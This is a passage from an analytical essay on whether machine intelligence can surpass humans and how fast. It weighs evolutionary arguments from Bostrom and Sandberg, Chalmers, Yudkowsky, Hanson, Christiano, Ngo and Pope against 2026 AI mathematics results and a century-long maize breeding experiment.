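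Evolution could not produce some designs, such as a high-performance silicon chip, however useful they might have been to an animal. Bostrom and Sandberg warn against relying on this explanation too freely, because if neurons could have done the same job in another way, we would still have to explain why they don't. Speed is a fairly safe example, since no known neuron switches nearly as fast as a transistor. Selection also gets stuck at local optima, which an engineer may escape by planning several changes at once.

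Evolution may also have had too little time to make humans more intelligent. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation with a 0.1 percent advantage takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old. (They call the mutation recessive, meaning it helps only those who inherit two copies, but their figure is right for one that helps every carrier. A recessive mutation would take about ten million generations.) Human intelligence may therefore still have been rising when people took up farming and science.

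Answering the challenge removes an objection, but it doesn't show that improvement is easy, and Bostrom and Sandberg say an enhancement can pass their test and still fail. The challenge also has less force against machines than against drugs, because it is based on the risk of tampering with a body whose parts evolved together, which building a computer doesn't involve.

### What holds brains back

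The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy, or roughly 20 watts. In newborns, it uses about 60 percent. If energy use rises in proportion to size, a brain 10 percent larger would have required our ancestors to find 2 percent more food every day, including during famines. Today, that extra food would be about 40 kilocalories a day, or less than half an apple. Machines can have as much energy as their owners will pay for. A single Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, the power used by about 35 brains.

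Birth also limits brain size. Walking upright restricts the width of the pelvis, and the baby's head has to fit through it. According to an essay in Inference, selection for larger adult brains therefore forced women to give birth earlier, which is why human newborns are so helpless. Birth can't come much earlier than it does now, because premature babies often die. Caesarean sections have partly removed this limit for people, and it doesn't apply to machines.

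More of a brain's growth can happen after birth, but a long childhood used to be dangerous, since a child might die before having children of its own. Training a large model takes months, which is something like a childhood. But developers can train a model once and then run as many copies as they have chips for, while every child has to learn to read from the beginning.

Even without these problems, brains might not be able to get much better. *The Limits of Intelligence*, by Douglas Fox in Scientific American, argues that the laws of physics may stop them from improving much. According to a forum summary of the article, the fibres between neurons have to be thicker to carry signals faster, but thicker fibres push the neurons further apart, which cancels the gain. A larger brain also needs more energy, and its signals have further to travel.

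These limits apply to living tissue. A signal travelling at 100 metres a second, which is fast for a nerve fibre, takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Computers also slow down when their parts are far apart, but light in an optical fibre covers 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer that wide could send a message from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

But more hardware doesn't guarantee more intelligence. Elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours. Among people, the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability is about 0.33 in Bostrom and Sandberg's chapter and about 0.4 in the 2021 update, so size accounts for only 11 to 16 percent of the variation in ability (the square of the correlation).

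### Differences between people

The rest of the variation can't come from large differences in design, because all human brains are built on nearly the same plan. Some people conclude that AI will pass through the human range very quickly. They argue that if only a tiny difference separates the slowest person from Einstein, a machine that matches the slowest person should soon overtake Einstein.

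Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this argument because the cleverest people may just be better copies of the same design, rather than have a better design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but run at very different speeds. If a slow one has a broken fuel tank, somebody can mend it in an afternoon, because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already been done. An inventor whose vehicle is almost as fast as the broken rocket car might still be two centuries away from building a working one. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's, yet AI did not quickly overtake living people after it passed the level of dead people years ago.

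Her candidate for the broken fuel tank is harmful mutations. New ones keep arising and selection removes them slowly, so everybody carries some. Suppose that each child is born with an average of one new mutation that slightly impairs the brain, and that each such mutation costs its bearer 1 percent of their offspring. If people carry *n* of these mutations on average, selection removes about 0.01*n* per generation. The number stops changing when losses equal gains, at *n* = 100. In general, with *U* new mutations per birth that each reduce offspring by a fraction *s*,

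$$n = \frac{U}{s}.$$

The number of these mutations a person carries then varies by chance around the average, with a standard deviation of about √*n*, which is 10 here, so one person might carry 80 and another 120. This variation doesn't depend on how hard it is to design a better brain, and would be just as large if improving on the human design were trivial or impossible.

The same calculation suggests that there is room above the human range. Someone with none of these mutations would be ten standard deviations from the average, and nobody among eight billion people would be close to that. If the effects added up and nothing else mattered, that person would be far cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, without any change to the basic design. But the effects may well not add up over such a distance, and nobody knows how much of the variation in intelligence comes from harmful mutations.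 Grace doesn't claim that they explain most of it, but she thinks the possibility is likely enough to make human differences weak evidence about how hard it is to design something cleverer.

### Whether builders can keep going

A machine that merely equals people is no use to this argument unless its makers can improve it. Chalmers argues that they can:

1. If people produce AI, they will produce it by an extendible method.
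2. If the method is extendible, they will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce AI more intelligent than any human.

He defines an extendible method as one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He thinks premises 2 and 3 follow immediately from this definition, so only premise 1 needs defending. He thinks ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are all likely to qualify, since people can usually find ways to improve a program or a learning algorithm.

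Premise 3 needs more support than the definition gives it. Chalmers counts a system as AI if it equals an average person, but the conclusion requires one that surpasses the most intelligent person. A method could be easy to improve a little and still reach its limit between those two levels. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever, and Chalmers replied that this step needs only a small, finite extension. But that extension has to cover the whole gap, and Grace's rocket cars are a reason not to assume that the gap is small in engineering terms.

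Humans were the first species on Earth to build a civilization, so we are probably nearer to the minimum intelligence needed for one than to the maximum possible. Even McDermott agreed that the two are unlikely to be the same. An opponent could also claim that people are already about as intelligent as any system can be, but Chalmers thinks it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the upper limit.

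A subtler objection is that human intelligence is at a local maximum, so more intelligent systems are possible but there is no easy path to them from ours. Chalmers replies that intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways, so at least one of them probably leads to greater intelligence. He adds that designers can go straight to a distant design that looks promising, which he calls "hill-leaping". The first reply is weaker than it seems, because selection has already made many of the small improvements that were available to our ancestors. The changes that remain may well be bad ones, whereas it would be surprising if every small change to a randomly chosen design made it worse. Chalmers's conclusion still stands, because selection was improving fitness, which often differs from intelligence, and because a machine built on another plan doesn't start from the same place as a brain.

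The machine-learning systems that developers actually built seemed to face a different limit, because a network that perfectly imitated human writing would be no cleverer than the people who wrote it. Reinforcement learning can take a network beyond that level when a computer can check the results, and mathematical proofs are among the easiest results to check.

### Results beyond the best human work

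As recently as 2025, AI's results on open problems in mathematics were useful but modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

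In August 2026 Anthropic described a much harder test in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*. An employee asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. That distribution depends on the points where the zeta function equals zero. According to the hypothesis, all of these zeros lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the minimum share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent.

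The next month an internal OpenAI model settled a question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. This was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. By October AI had also proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the proof and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

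Then, on November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. He said he had discovered it "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independently written programs had checked the logic, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis.

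Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years, so this result clearly goes beyond what people had managed by themselves. It is harder to say how far Claude alone exceeds them. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a description of the work as months of repeated attempts guided by an expert, so the proof shows what AI can do with a very good mathematician. Most of the several hundred results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, which makes them better evidence of what AI can do with little help.

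Some of the advantage may come from stamina and breadth. Torres reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person writing ten pages every working day would need about a hundred years to match that. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, which is a great deal for any one person to master. Mathematicians haven't yet understood the proof, so they can't judge how deep its new ideas are.

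An advantage over humans would still matter if it were mostly stamina and breadth. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, but he asks readers to imagine a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thinks such a being would be many levels beyond us, even if its methods of thinking were no better than ours.

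### From mathematics to other abilities

These results show that human brains are not at the limit of what a physical system can do in mathematics. Whether they show the same for general intelligence depends on how closely mathematical ability is tied to other abilities. Claude is a general system, unlike a chess program, since people use the same family of models to write software and answer questions on almost any subject. But its one superhuman ability is in mathematics, and its other abilities could still be at any level.

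People who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. Chalmers warns that these correlations may not hold in artificial systems. One reason to expect them to be weaker is that some skills are easier to train than others. A computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on a huge number of problems and learn from every success. No program can reliably check whether a diplomatic strategy is wise, and the people who could judge it might have to wait years for the outcome.

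The optimality challenge also suggests that mathematics is one of the easiest fields for machines to surpass people in. If our ancestors rarely counted past ten, selection never adapted the brain to proving theorems, and even the best mathematicians rely on abilities that evolved for other purposes. Beating them is therefore weak evidence that machines can do much better than people at recognizing a face or climbing a tree, which selection has been improving for millions of years. But most desk work, including designing AI systems, is as recent as mathematics, so evolution gives no reason to think that people are close to the best possible at it.

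## What human ancestry suggests about returns to further improvement

Knowing that intelligence can exceed the human level doesn't help a forecaster much without knowing how hard further improvement is. Each step might take about as much work as the last one, or ten times as much. Our own ancestry is the best natural record of a lineage becoming more intelligent. In his paper on the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky uses that record to argue that returns to improvement (the progress that each additional unit of effort or intelligence produces) held up all the way from apes to people. If he is right, we could also expect good returns from a machine working on its own design.

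### From ape brains to an intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He doesn't think size can be the whole difference, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If scaling up an ape's brain were enough to make a human, it would probably have taken much less than five million years. The brain's algorithms, meaning the ways its circuits process information, must have improved as well. But the improved algorithms didn't need a brain a hundred times as large, which counts against the view that every modest gain in intelligence requires multiplying the hardware.

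The second step is that selection tends to shift an animal's energy among its brain, its immune system and other uses until an extra calorie brings the same benefit everywhere. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do its usual work on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking is worth little, the brain should shrink and the saved energy should go to other uses. If extra thinking is worth a lot, the brain should grow, because each calorie it uses now brings more benefit than before. When greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource, economists call it the Jevons paradox. Hominid brains grew, so Yudkowsky concludes that the returns on thinking can't have been falling sharply.

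He counts 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had needed ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second interval should have been far longer than the first.

According to the formulas for fixation, a mutation with a very small advantage rarely spreads through a population. Yudkowsky uses this to answer the possible objection that the later improvements to the brain were tiny and that selection accumulated more of them. If improvements had come to give their bearers almost no advantage, the brain's evolution would nearly have stopped.

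Yudkowsky then extends the argument from hominids to machines. Natural selection acted on brains from outside, and intelligence rose at a steady or slightly increasing rate. If a mind instead improved itself, and put more optimization into doing so as it became more intelligent, the steady rise would accelerate. Yudkowsky therefore expects that a system improving itself without outside help will usually either stall at a low level or undergo an intelligence explosion.

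### Diminishing returns that would still enlarge a brain

The energy step is the most original part of the argument, but it rules out less than it seems to. Let *a* be the efficiency of the brain's algorithms, *B* its size and *c* the cost in offspring of each unit of brain, so that *aB* is the amount of thinking it does. Suppose the value of one more unit of thinking falls as the total grows, in proportion to 1/(*aB*)^*θ*, where a larger *θ* means that returns fall faster. Selection settles where another unit of brain is worth exactly what it costs:

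$$\frac{a}{(aB)^{\theta}} = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B = \frac{a^{(1-\theta)/\theta}}{c^{1/\theta}}.$$

Better algorithms enlarge the brain if *θ* is below 1 and shrink it if *θ* is above 1. Brain growth is therefore evidence against very sharply diminishing returns, but not against milder ones. If *θ* is one half, for example, doubling the algorithms' efficiency doubles the brain's size. The brain then does four times as much thinking, but the next unit of thinking is worth half as much as before. The growth of hominid brains is thus consistent with the view of a physicist quoted in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, who thinks it very likely that adding brain cells brings diminishing returns.

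The cost of brain tissue, *c*, may also have fallen. Tools, meat and cooking gave our ancestors more energy for less effort, and energy that is easier to get enlarges the brain even if the algorithms stay the same. Without better algorithms, a 3.5-fold larger brain would require *c* to fall 3.5-fold if *θ* is 1, and about twelvefold if *θ* is 2. Nobody knows how far *c* fell, because the relevant cost is lost offspring, not calories.

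The argument can also understate returns. Selection favours a bigger brain only if it produces better thinking and better thinking leads to more children. Yudkowsky points out that the second link can be weak, since the mathematician John von Neumann, by reputation one of the cleverest people who ever lived, had only one child. An AI developer cares only about whether a change produces better thinking. If hominid brains had stopped growing because cleverness no longer led to more children, their size would not show how much cleverer a larger brain could be.

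### Checking the fossils

Yudkowsky's dates and sizes need some revision. In round figures, the record now looks like this:

| Species | When it lived | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | about 390 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–2.9 million years ago | about 450 |
| Early *Homo erectus* | 2.0–1.5 million years ago | 550–900 |
| Late *Homo erectus* | after 1 million years ago | 900–1,200 |
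| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 years ago | about 1,450 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–60,000 years ago | about 420 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago to today | about 1,350 |

The human brain is about 3.5 times the size of a chimpanzee's, a little less than Yudkowsky's figure. The oldest known *Australopithecus* lived about 4.2 million years ago, the oldest *Homo erectus* about 2 million and the oldest *Homo sapiens* about 300,000. With these dates, his two intervals are 2.2 and 1.7 million years. The second is about three quarters as long as the first, compared with a little over half in his figures, but still far from ten times as long. If early *Homo erectus* had a brain of around 700 cm³, the first interval added 250 cm³ and the second added 650, which supports his description of the growth as linear or somewhat faster.

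Human brains, however, have not grown in the last 300,000 years and may have shrunk slightly. By the logic of the Jevons argument, this could mean that returns finally fell sharply, and Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that something like this is plausible. Another possible explanation is that childbirth constrained head size, although he doubts that it sets a hard limit, since many people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived.

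Brain volume is a poor measure of what a brain can do. *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominid from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain hardly bigger than a chimpanzee's, yet researchers have found stone tools alongside its bones. Technology did not advance in step with brain size in our own lineage either. Hominids began making handaxes about 1.8 million years ago and kept making much the same tool for over a million years while their brains grew by hundreds of cubic centimetres. Farming, writing and machines all appeared in the last 12,000 years or so, when brains were not growing. Yudkowsky says that tools, campfires and throat anatomy also improved at a roughly steady rate, but he admits that he is hand-waving. A critic could choose other markers and find long stagnation followed by rapid advance.

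### Equal times, unequal effort

Even a steady rise in intelligence would not show steady returns unless selection for intelligence had been equally strong throughout, and it probably wasn't. Once hominids depended on tools and speech, intelligence mattered more in competition among them than it does among scorpions.

The formula for fixation shows how much this could hide. Suppose a typical useful mutation improves thinking by an amount *g*, and each unit of improvement raises the number of offspring by a fraction *w*. The mutation's advantage is then *wg*, and its chance of spreading is 2*wg*. If *M* such mutations arise in each generation and don't depend on one another, thinking improves at a rate of

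$$M \times 2wg \times g = 2Mwg^2$$

per generation. If *g* falls by half, *w* has to rise fourfold to keep up the pace. If *g* falls to a tenth, *w* has to rise a hundredfold. That sounds extreme, but the advantage of each mutation would then rise only tenfold, for instance from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, which is biologically quite ordinary. Returns on each mutation could have fallen by a factor of ten while the fossils showed a steady climb.

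Yudkowsky grants much of this. He considers the possibility that selection on brains has been a thousand times stronger since *Homo erectus*, so that the last 1.8 million years contributed as much selection on brains as all earlier evolution. But he thinks this should mainly persuade us that the mental gap between chimpanzees and humans is very large. He argues that inferring sharply falling returns from the evolutionary record requires assuming that small mental advantages led to disproportionately more offspring.

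Sexual selection can greatly reward small differences in intelligence. If everyone tries to mate with whoever seems cleverest, being slightly cleverer than one's rivals can make one much more likely to reproduce, even if it helps little with anything else. DeLong's *Would You Have Bet on the East African Plains Ape 75000 Years Ago?* presents an argument that something similar must have happened, because human brains are too great a burden on the body to have evolved in response to a fixed environment. On this view they resemble the antlers of the Irish elk, which grew enormous through competition within the species. Yudkowsky accepts that gains of this kind should count for less, since a machine working on a scientific problem gets no outsize reward for being only slightly better. Nobody has measured how much of the growth in human brains came from such competition.

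Larger rewards could have come from culture as well as from mates. A hominid that could learn toolmaking from others had more to gain from a better memory than an ape with no one to learn useful skills from, so culture alone could have raised *w* a great deal.

Yudkowsky also cites the dominance of a single species as evidence against diminishing returns. If later improvements were much harder than earlier ones, he argues, slower lineages should have had time to catch up with the leader. Poison, by comparison, is common to millions of species, and no single species dominates its use. But the present is unusual, because a hundred thousand years ago *Homo sapiens* shared the planet with Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* and probably others. These included close competitors of the sort he says we should expect if returns diminished, and they later disappeared.

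His observation about anatomy is stronger. A human brain looks mostly like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, with no major new organs. Complex machinery needs a series of mutations that build on one another, and a few hundred thousand generations don't leave time for many such series, however strong the selection. The changes that separated us from chimpanzees must therefore have been fairly shallow. That makes it more likely that modest changes to a mind can have large effects, but it doesn't show whether further modest changes would too.

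### A gain that happens only once

The most serious rival explanation for the human lead is that it came mainly from something other than better brains. Heath, in *Harari vs. Henrich*, lists intelligence, language, cooperation and culture as the four things that set people apart. Stout and Hecht (2017) use the term "individual cognition" for accounts in which intelligence came first and cleverer individuals then produced richer culture. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue instead that human brilliance comes from communities sharing information over many generations, not from innate brainpower.

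In 1854, for example, Isaac Strain led an American expedition of handpicked outdoorsmen into the rainforest of what is now Panama, where they ran short of food. They had human brains, language and every reason to cooperate, but they couldn't work out how to make the fishhooks and canoes that the local Kuna people used every day. They lived largely on palm nuts, whose acid dissolved their teeth, and six died before a British party with Kuna guides rescued the rest.

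Chimpanzees can do surprisingly well on tasks where culture doesn't help. Collins (2016), in *Henrich’s The Secret of Our Success*, describes tests in which a trained chimpanzee often beats people at recalling the order of digits flashed briefly on a screen. Chimpanzees can also settle on the best strategy in a simple guessing game faster than humans do. But these tests measure quick memory and reaction to an opponent, and few of the skills that built civilization depend on either.

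Culture can also produce a sudden jump from a gradual change in ability. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The skill then survives for an average of

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

rounds of copying, counting the one that fails. At 90 percent accuracy that is 10 rounds, at 95 percent it is 20, and at 99 percent it is 100. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, cites experiments by Lewis and Laland that point to this effect. A species whose memory and attention improved slowly could go from losing most of its inventions to keeping them, and inventions that last can serve as the basis for others. The brain would have changed only a little.

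Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously and argues both sides of it. He first objects that although people landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, people are also far more numerous and can talk, and whatever those advantages explain can't be credited to better brains. He replies that the causes can't be separated so neatly. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably never understand linear algebra. Experience with captive apes supports him. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by human language, have learned at most a few hundred signs and nothing like full grammar.

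If learning to accumulate knowledge was a threshold, humanity has crossed it, and nobody can gain by crossing it again. But people may be barely past it, since they can't copy a complete skill from one head to another, as "thousands of mutually telepathic Einsteins" could. A counterargument is that the first 1 percent of sharing might matter more than the other 99. A thousand people who share a little might outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share perfectly might not outdo a hundred million who share a little. Yudkowsky asks why, in that case, the printing press seemed to bring greater gains than writing or speech had.

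Yudkowsky considers a second threshold, that of generality. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there is nothing further to gain. Yudkowsky finds this much less convincing, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, so our species can't be far over any such threshold. He is willing to believe that hominids crossed important thresholds, but is very doubtful that a species as young as ours has crossed them all.

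That judgement is sensible, but the fossil record neither supports nor refutes it. Yudkowsky himself says that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain. A single large gain from culture would leave one language-using species dominating the planet, and so would a series of repeatable gains from better brains.

One weakness of the threshold account is that it tends to name a single cause. *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* lists six key steps on the way from apes to people, including a new diet, walking upright, collective foraging and language. Cause and effect may also be circular. Heyes (2020), in *Culture*, suggests that complex human thinking may be a product of cultural selection instead of its source. If so, it may not be possible to cleanly separate how much of the human lead comes from brains and how much from culture.

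### Hanson's objection

Hanson, the economist who defends the hard-steps model, argued for the cultural explanation in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He said he had "yet to comprehend" how comparing chimpanzee and human brain sizes could show that designing minds doesn't have diminishing returns. He agreed that evolution's clumsiness suggests better designs exist, but disputed that anyone could quickly find a large number of powerful ones.

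By 2011 Hanson had developed a fuller account, in which our ancestors' main advantage over chimpanzees was accumulating insights through culture, helped by language, free hands and wide travel. He argued that culture gives little benefit until it has enough support and a great deal after that, so human dominance doesn't require any large improvement in the brain's architecture. Yudkowsky had pointed out that chimpanzees can't work as scientists in human society. Hanson replied that people with low IQs can't either, and that there is no reason to think these people's brains lack some special architecture. He added that chimpanzees can't fill even simple jobs because most animals, including many that are clever enough to understand orders, refuse to take them.

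He also compared the arrival of humans with the arrival of farming and of industry, the other two events that caused large, lasting increases in the rate of growth. In his view, all three came mainly from better ways of spreading innovations, and the gains from each were spread more evenly than those from the one before. Latecomers to farming and industry could copy the leaders, whereas chimpanzees couldn't copy humans. From this he predicted that superintelligent machines would owe most of their ability to vast knowledge and computing power and only a little to architecture, and that no single project would get far ahead of the others.

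Three events are a small sample, and Hanson himself calls them a weak guide. Yudkowsky's deeper complaint is that everyone who forecasts by historical comparison picks a different history. *Surprised by Brains*, one of his posts from the debate, imagines two observers who have seen the whole history of life except for intelligence. One predicts that brains and language will begin a new era of design. The other, a sceptic, takes this to mean a speed advantage of perhaps 50 percent, because he is extrapolating from a past that contained nothing like a human. But the dialogue shows only that such surprises are possible, and anyone who forecasts a radical break could use the same defence.

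### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took up the case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which Ngo quotes at length. Christiano explains the human leap by arguing that evolution had not been selecting for anything like a scientist's abilities. A chimpanzee's success depends little on designing technology or building up culture, so it would not be surprising if simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at both. When conditions changed and those abilities became advantageous, they improved very fast. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even though the group gains enormously.

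He concludes that evolution makes gradual progress on what it selects for and can make abrupt progress on everything else. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so usefulness should improve gradually. *Arguments about fast takeoff* argues that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a worse version of general AI would have almost as large an impact. Weaker systems would therefore affect the world before the strong ones arrived. The main historical exception it gives is nuclear weapons.

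If Christiano is right, the speed of the last stretch of human evolution shows how quickly selection can pick up neglected improvements. That speed would be a poor guide to returns in a field where engineers have been looking for improvements all along.

However, evolution didn't select our ancestors for science either. As Yudkowsky observes, people program computers with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows and outwitting one another. Whatever selection improved in hominids also worked on problems that no hominid had faced before. A change in selection pressures explains why brains began improving faster, but doesn't by itself explain why the resulting intelligence was so general.

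Ngo accepts that Christiano may be right about chimpanzees but questions whether engineers would catch what evolution missed. He gives only a 30 percent chance that people will pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. For example, researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's critical book *Perceptrons*. Developers of modern networks also choose a training goal and let an automatic process find the rest, and that process may leave an ability undeveloped, as evolution did. And if computing power multiplies the value of a good idea, an idea discovered late will cause a bigger jump.

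In *Are there simple changes to chimps*, a commenter replying to Ngo argues that simple changes must have existed, because otherwise humans could hardly have evolved. The commenter agrees that the real issue is whether people would miss the equivalent changes in AI. Ngo moved only slightly toward expecting a sudden takeoff, and noted that even Christiano's gradual takeoff is much faster than most people expect.

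### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, explains the leap differently. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues against the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems suddenly become far more capable and their safety training fails to keep up. People who expect this often cite human evolution as a precedent.

Pope describes evolution as one learning process wrapped around another. Natural selection adjusts the genes once per generation. In between, each animal's brain adjusts itself billions of times, assuming roughly one adjustment per second for thirty years. When the animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. Once humans could pass on a substantial part of what they knew, progress was bound to speed up enormously, even if their brains learned no better than before.

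AI training doesn't have this structure. Developers keep the trained network, rather than deleting it after a lifetime of learning and keeping only a slight change to its starting point, so there is no comparable loss of learning left to fix. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, another posting of the argument, therefore calls human evolution a very bad reference class for predicting AI capabilities.

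This is the clearest of the objections because it rests on a specific mechanism and a reason why AI lacks it, though AI may have it in part. A language model working on a long problem can discover useful methods, which are lost when the task ends unless someone saves them. Developers do save some, by training on successful attempts or letting the system keep notes. If they are still losing most of what their systems work out, a reliable way to keep and combine it would produce a jump for the same reason Pope gives. The size of the jump would depend on how much is being lost, which we can't learn from evolution.

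### Machines that start with human culture

These explanations lead to different predictions about systems that learn from human writing. If people pulled ahead by crossing a threshold into culture, language models crossed it in training and can't repeat the gain. Their abilities should rise quickly while they absorb what people know, then slow down when they have to discover things for themselves. Their abilities did rise quickly, but progress hasn't slowed in mathematics, where AI went from slightly improving on known solutions in 2025 to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. It may still slow in fields where no computer can check the answer.

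Hanson's emphasis on knowledge and computing power has held up well. OpenAI used about fifty million times as much computation to train GPT-6 Astra as it had used for its first GPT model, whereas the hominid brain grew only 3.5-fold. The comparison is imperfect, because brain size is more like the size of a network than the computation used to train it. Still, a forecaster who inferred from the hominid record that large gains would need only modest increases in hardware would have misjudged how developers achieved them. Hanson also looked right about shared progress when OpenAI and Anthropic each produced landmark mathematical results within a few months. He was less right about method, because he took seriously Cyc, a huge collection of facts that people entered by hand, while the successful systems extracted their knowledge from ordinary text with a general learning procedure.

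Christiano's prediction fits how AI became useful in stages. Weaker models had customers long before stronger ones proved famous theorems. But developers trained the early language models only to predict text, and many of the models' abilities appeared as by-products. That looks more like evolution than Christiano argued, and it is close to what Ngo warned about.

The cultural explanations are also compatible with rapid AI progress. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) objects that Yudkowsky treats human engineers as a constant, when education, computers and the internet have made them far more productive with almost the same genes. On that view, an intelligence explosion has been under way for some time, and machines are gradually taking over more of it. If the great accelerations of the past came from better ways of spreading what someone had learned, AI could bring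 another, because a computer can copy a trained network exactly, any number of times. In the formula for copying, *p* is then 1, and the chain never breaks. In the 2011 debate, Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one project would keep the gains or the whole world economy would share them.

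## What changes when the search has a goal

Breeders add a goal to evolution by choosing which plants or animals reproduce, but they rely on the same random mutations and inheritance as natural selection. Their results give some idea of how much of evolution's slowness came from its lack of a goal, at least for traits that a breeder can measure.

### A century of breeding maize

In 1896 the University of Illinois began breeding maize for oilier kernels. Each year the breeders analysed individual ears and planted seed from the oiliest, about one ear in five. *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (Smith, 1908) reports that ten generations raised the average oil content from 4.70 to 7.37 percent. By the 61st generation the strain had more oil than any unselected maize. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) gives the average after a hundred generations as 22.4 percent.

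Breeders describe such progress with a simple formula,

$$\text{gain per generation} = h^2 \times S,$$

where *S* is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the average and *h*², the heritability, is the share of that advantage that their offspring keep. In the first nine generations oil rose by 0.22 percentage points a generation and the heritability was 0.5, so the chosen ears must have had about 0.44 points more oil than average. Between the 59th and 100th generations the gain was still 0.16 points.

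Progress was fast partly because the breeders didn't have to wait for new mutations. Dudley's estimates imply that favourable variants already made up about a fifth of the copies of the relevant genes in the original maize. A variant with a 3 percent advantage takes about 200 generations to go from 20 percent of a population to 99 percent, compared with 875 to spread through half a million animals from a single copy. The breeders' variants probably had a larger advantage, since four ears in five left no offspring. Many genes also improved at once. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference between this strain and one the university bred for low oil, and that none accounted for more than 2 percent of the difference.

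The breeding had unwanted effects. Between the 65th and 100th generations, oil rose from 16.1 to 22.4 percent, while starch fell from 43.5 to 33.6 percent. Dudley expects it will be difficult to raise oil further without losing more starch. By the 70th generation, all the Illinois strains were also heavily inbred.

Breeders can also select for the wrong trait because of how they measure the one they want. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* describes an attempt to breed maize in which an artificially inserted gene was more active. The breeding instead selected for one of the plant's own genes, which had the same promoter (the stretch of DNA that controls when a gene is active).

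Oil content is an unusually convenient goal because a laboratory can measure it in every ear and the maize population already contained the useful variants. The experiment shows that a century of strict, consistent selection can move a trait far outside its natural range, but the plants are still maize and have no new organs. Someone breeding animals for intelligence would need a test as good as the one for oil, and would eventually need mutations that the population didn't yet have.

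### Adding learning and design

Engineers have another advantage over natural selection, because they can direct variation as well as selection. They propose changes they expect to help and pass on what they learn. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model that adds these abilities one at a time.

The model concerns individuals who choose between two actions in a changeable environment. Suppose that birds nest either on high ground, where chicks survive only in wet years, or by the river, where they survive only in dry years. If every bird nested on high ground, the first dry year would end the lineage. If 60 percent of years are wet, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60 percent of its birds nest on high ground. In general, if a fraction *p* of years are wet and a fraction *f* of the birds nest high, the lineage falls short of the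 best possible growth by

$$R = p \ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

per generation. Lo and Zhao call this quantity growth regret. It is zero when *f* equals *p*, and close to that point it rises with the square of the difference.

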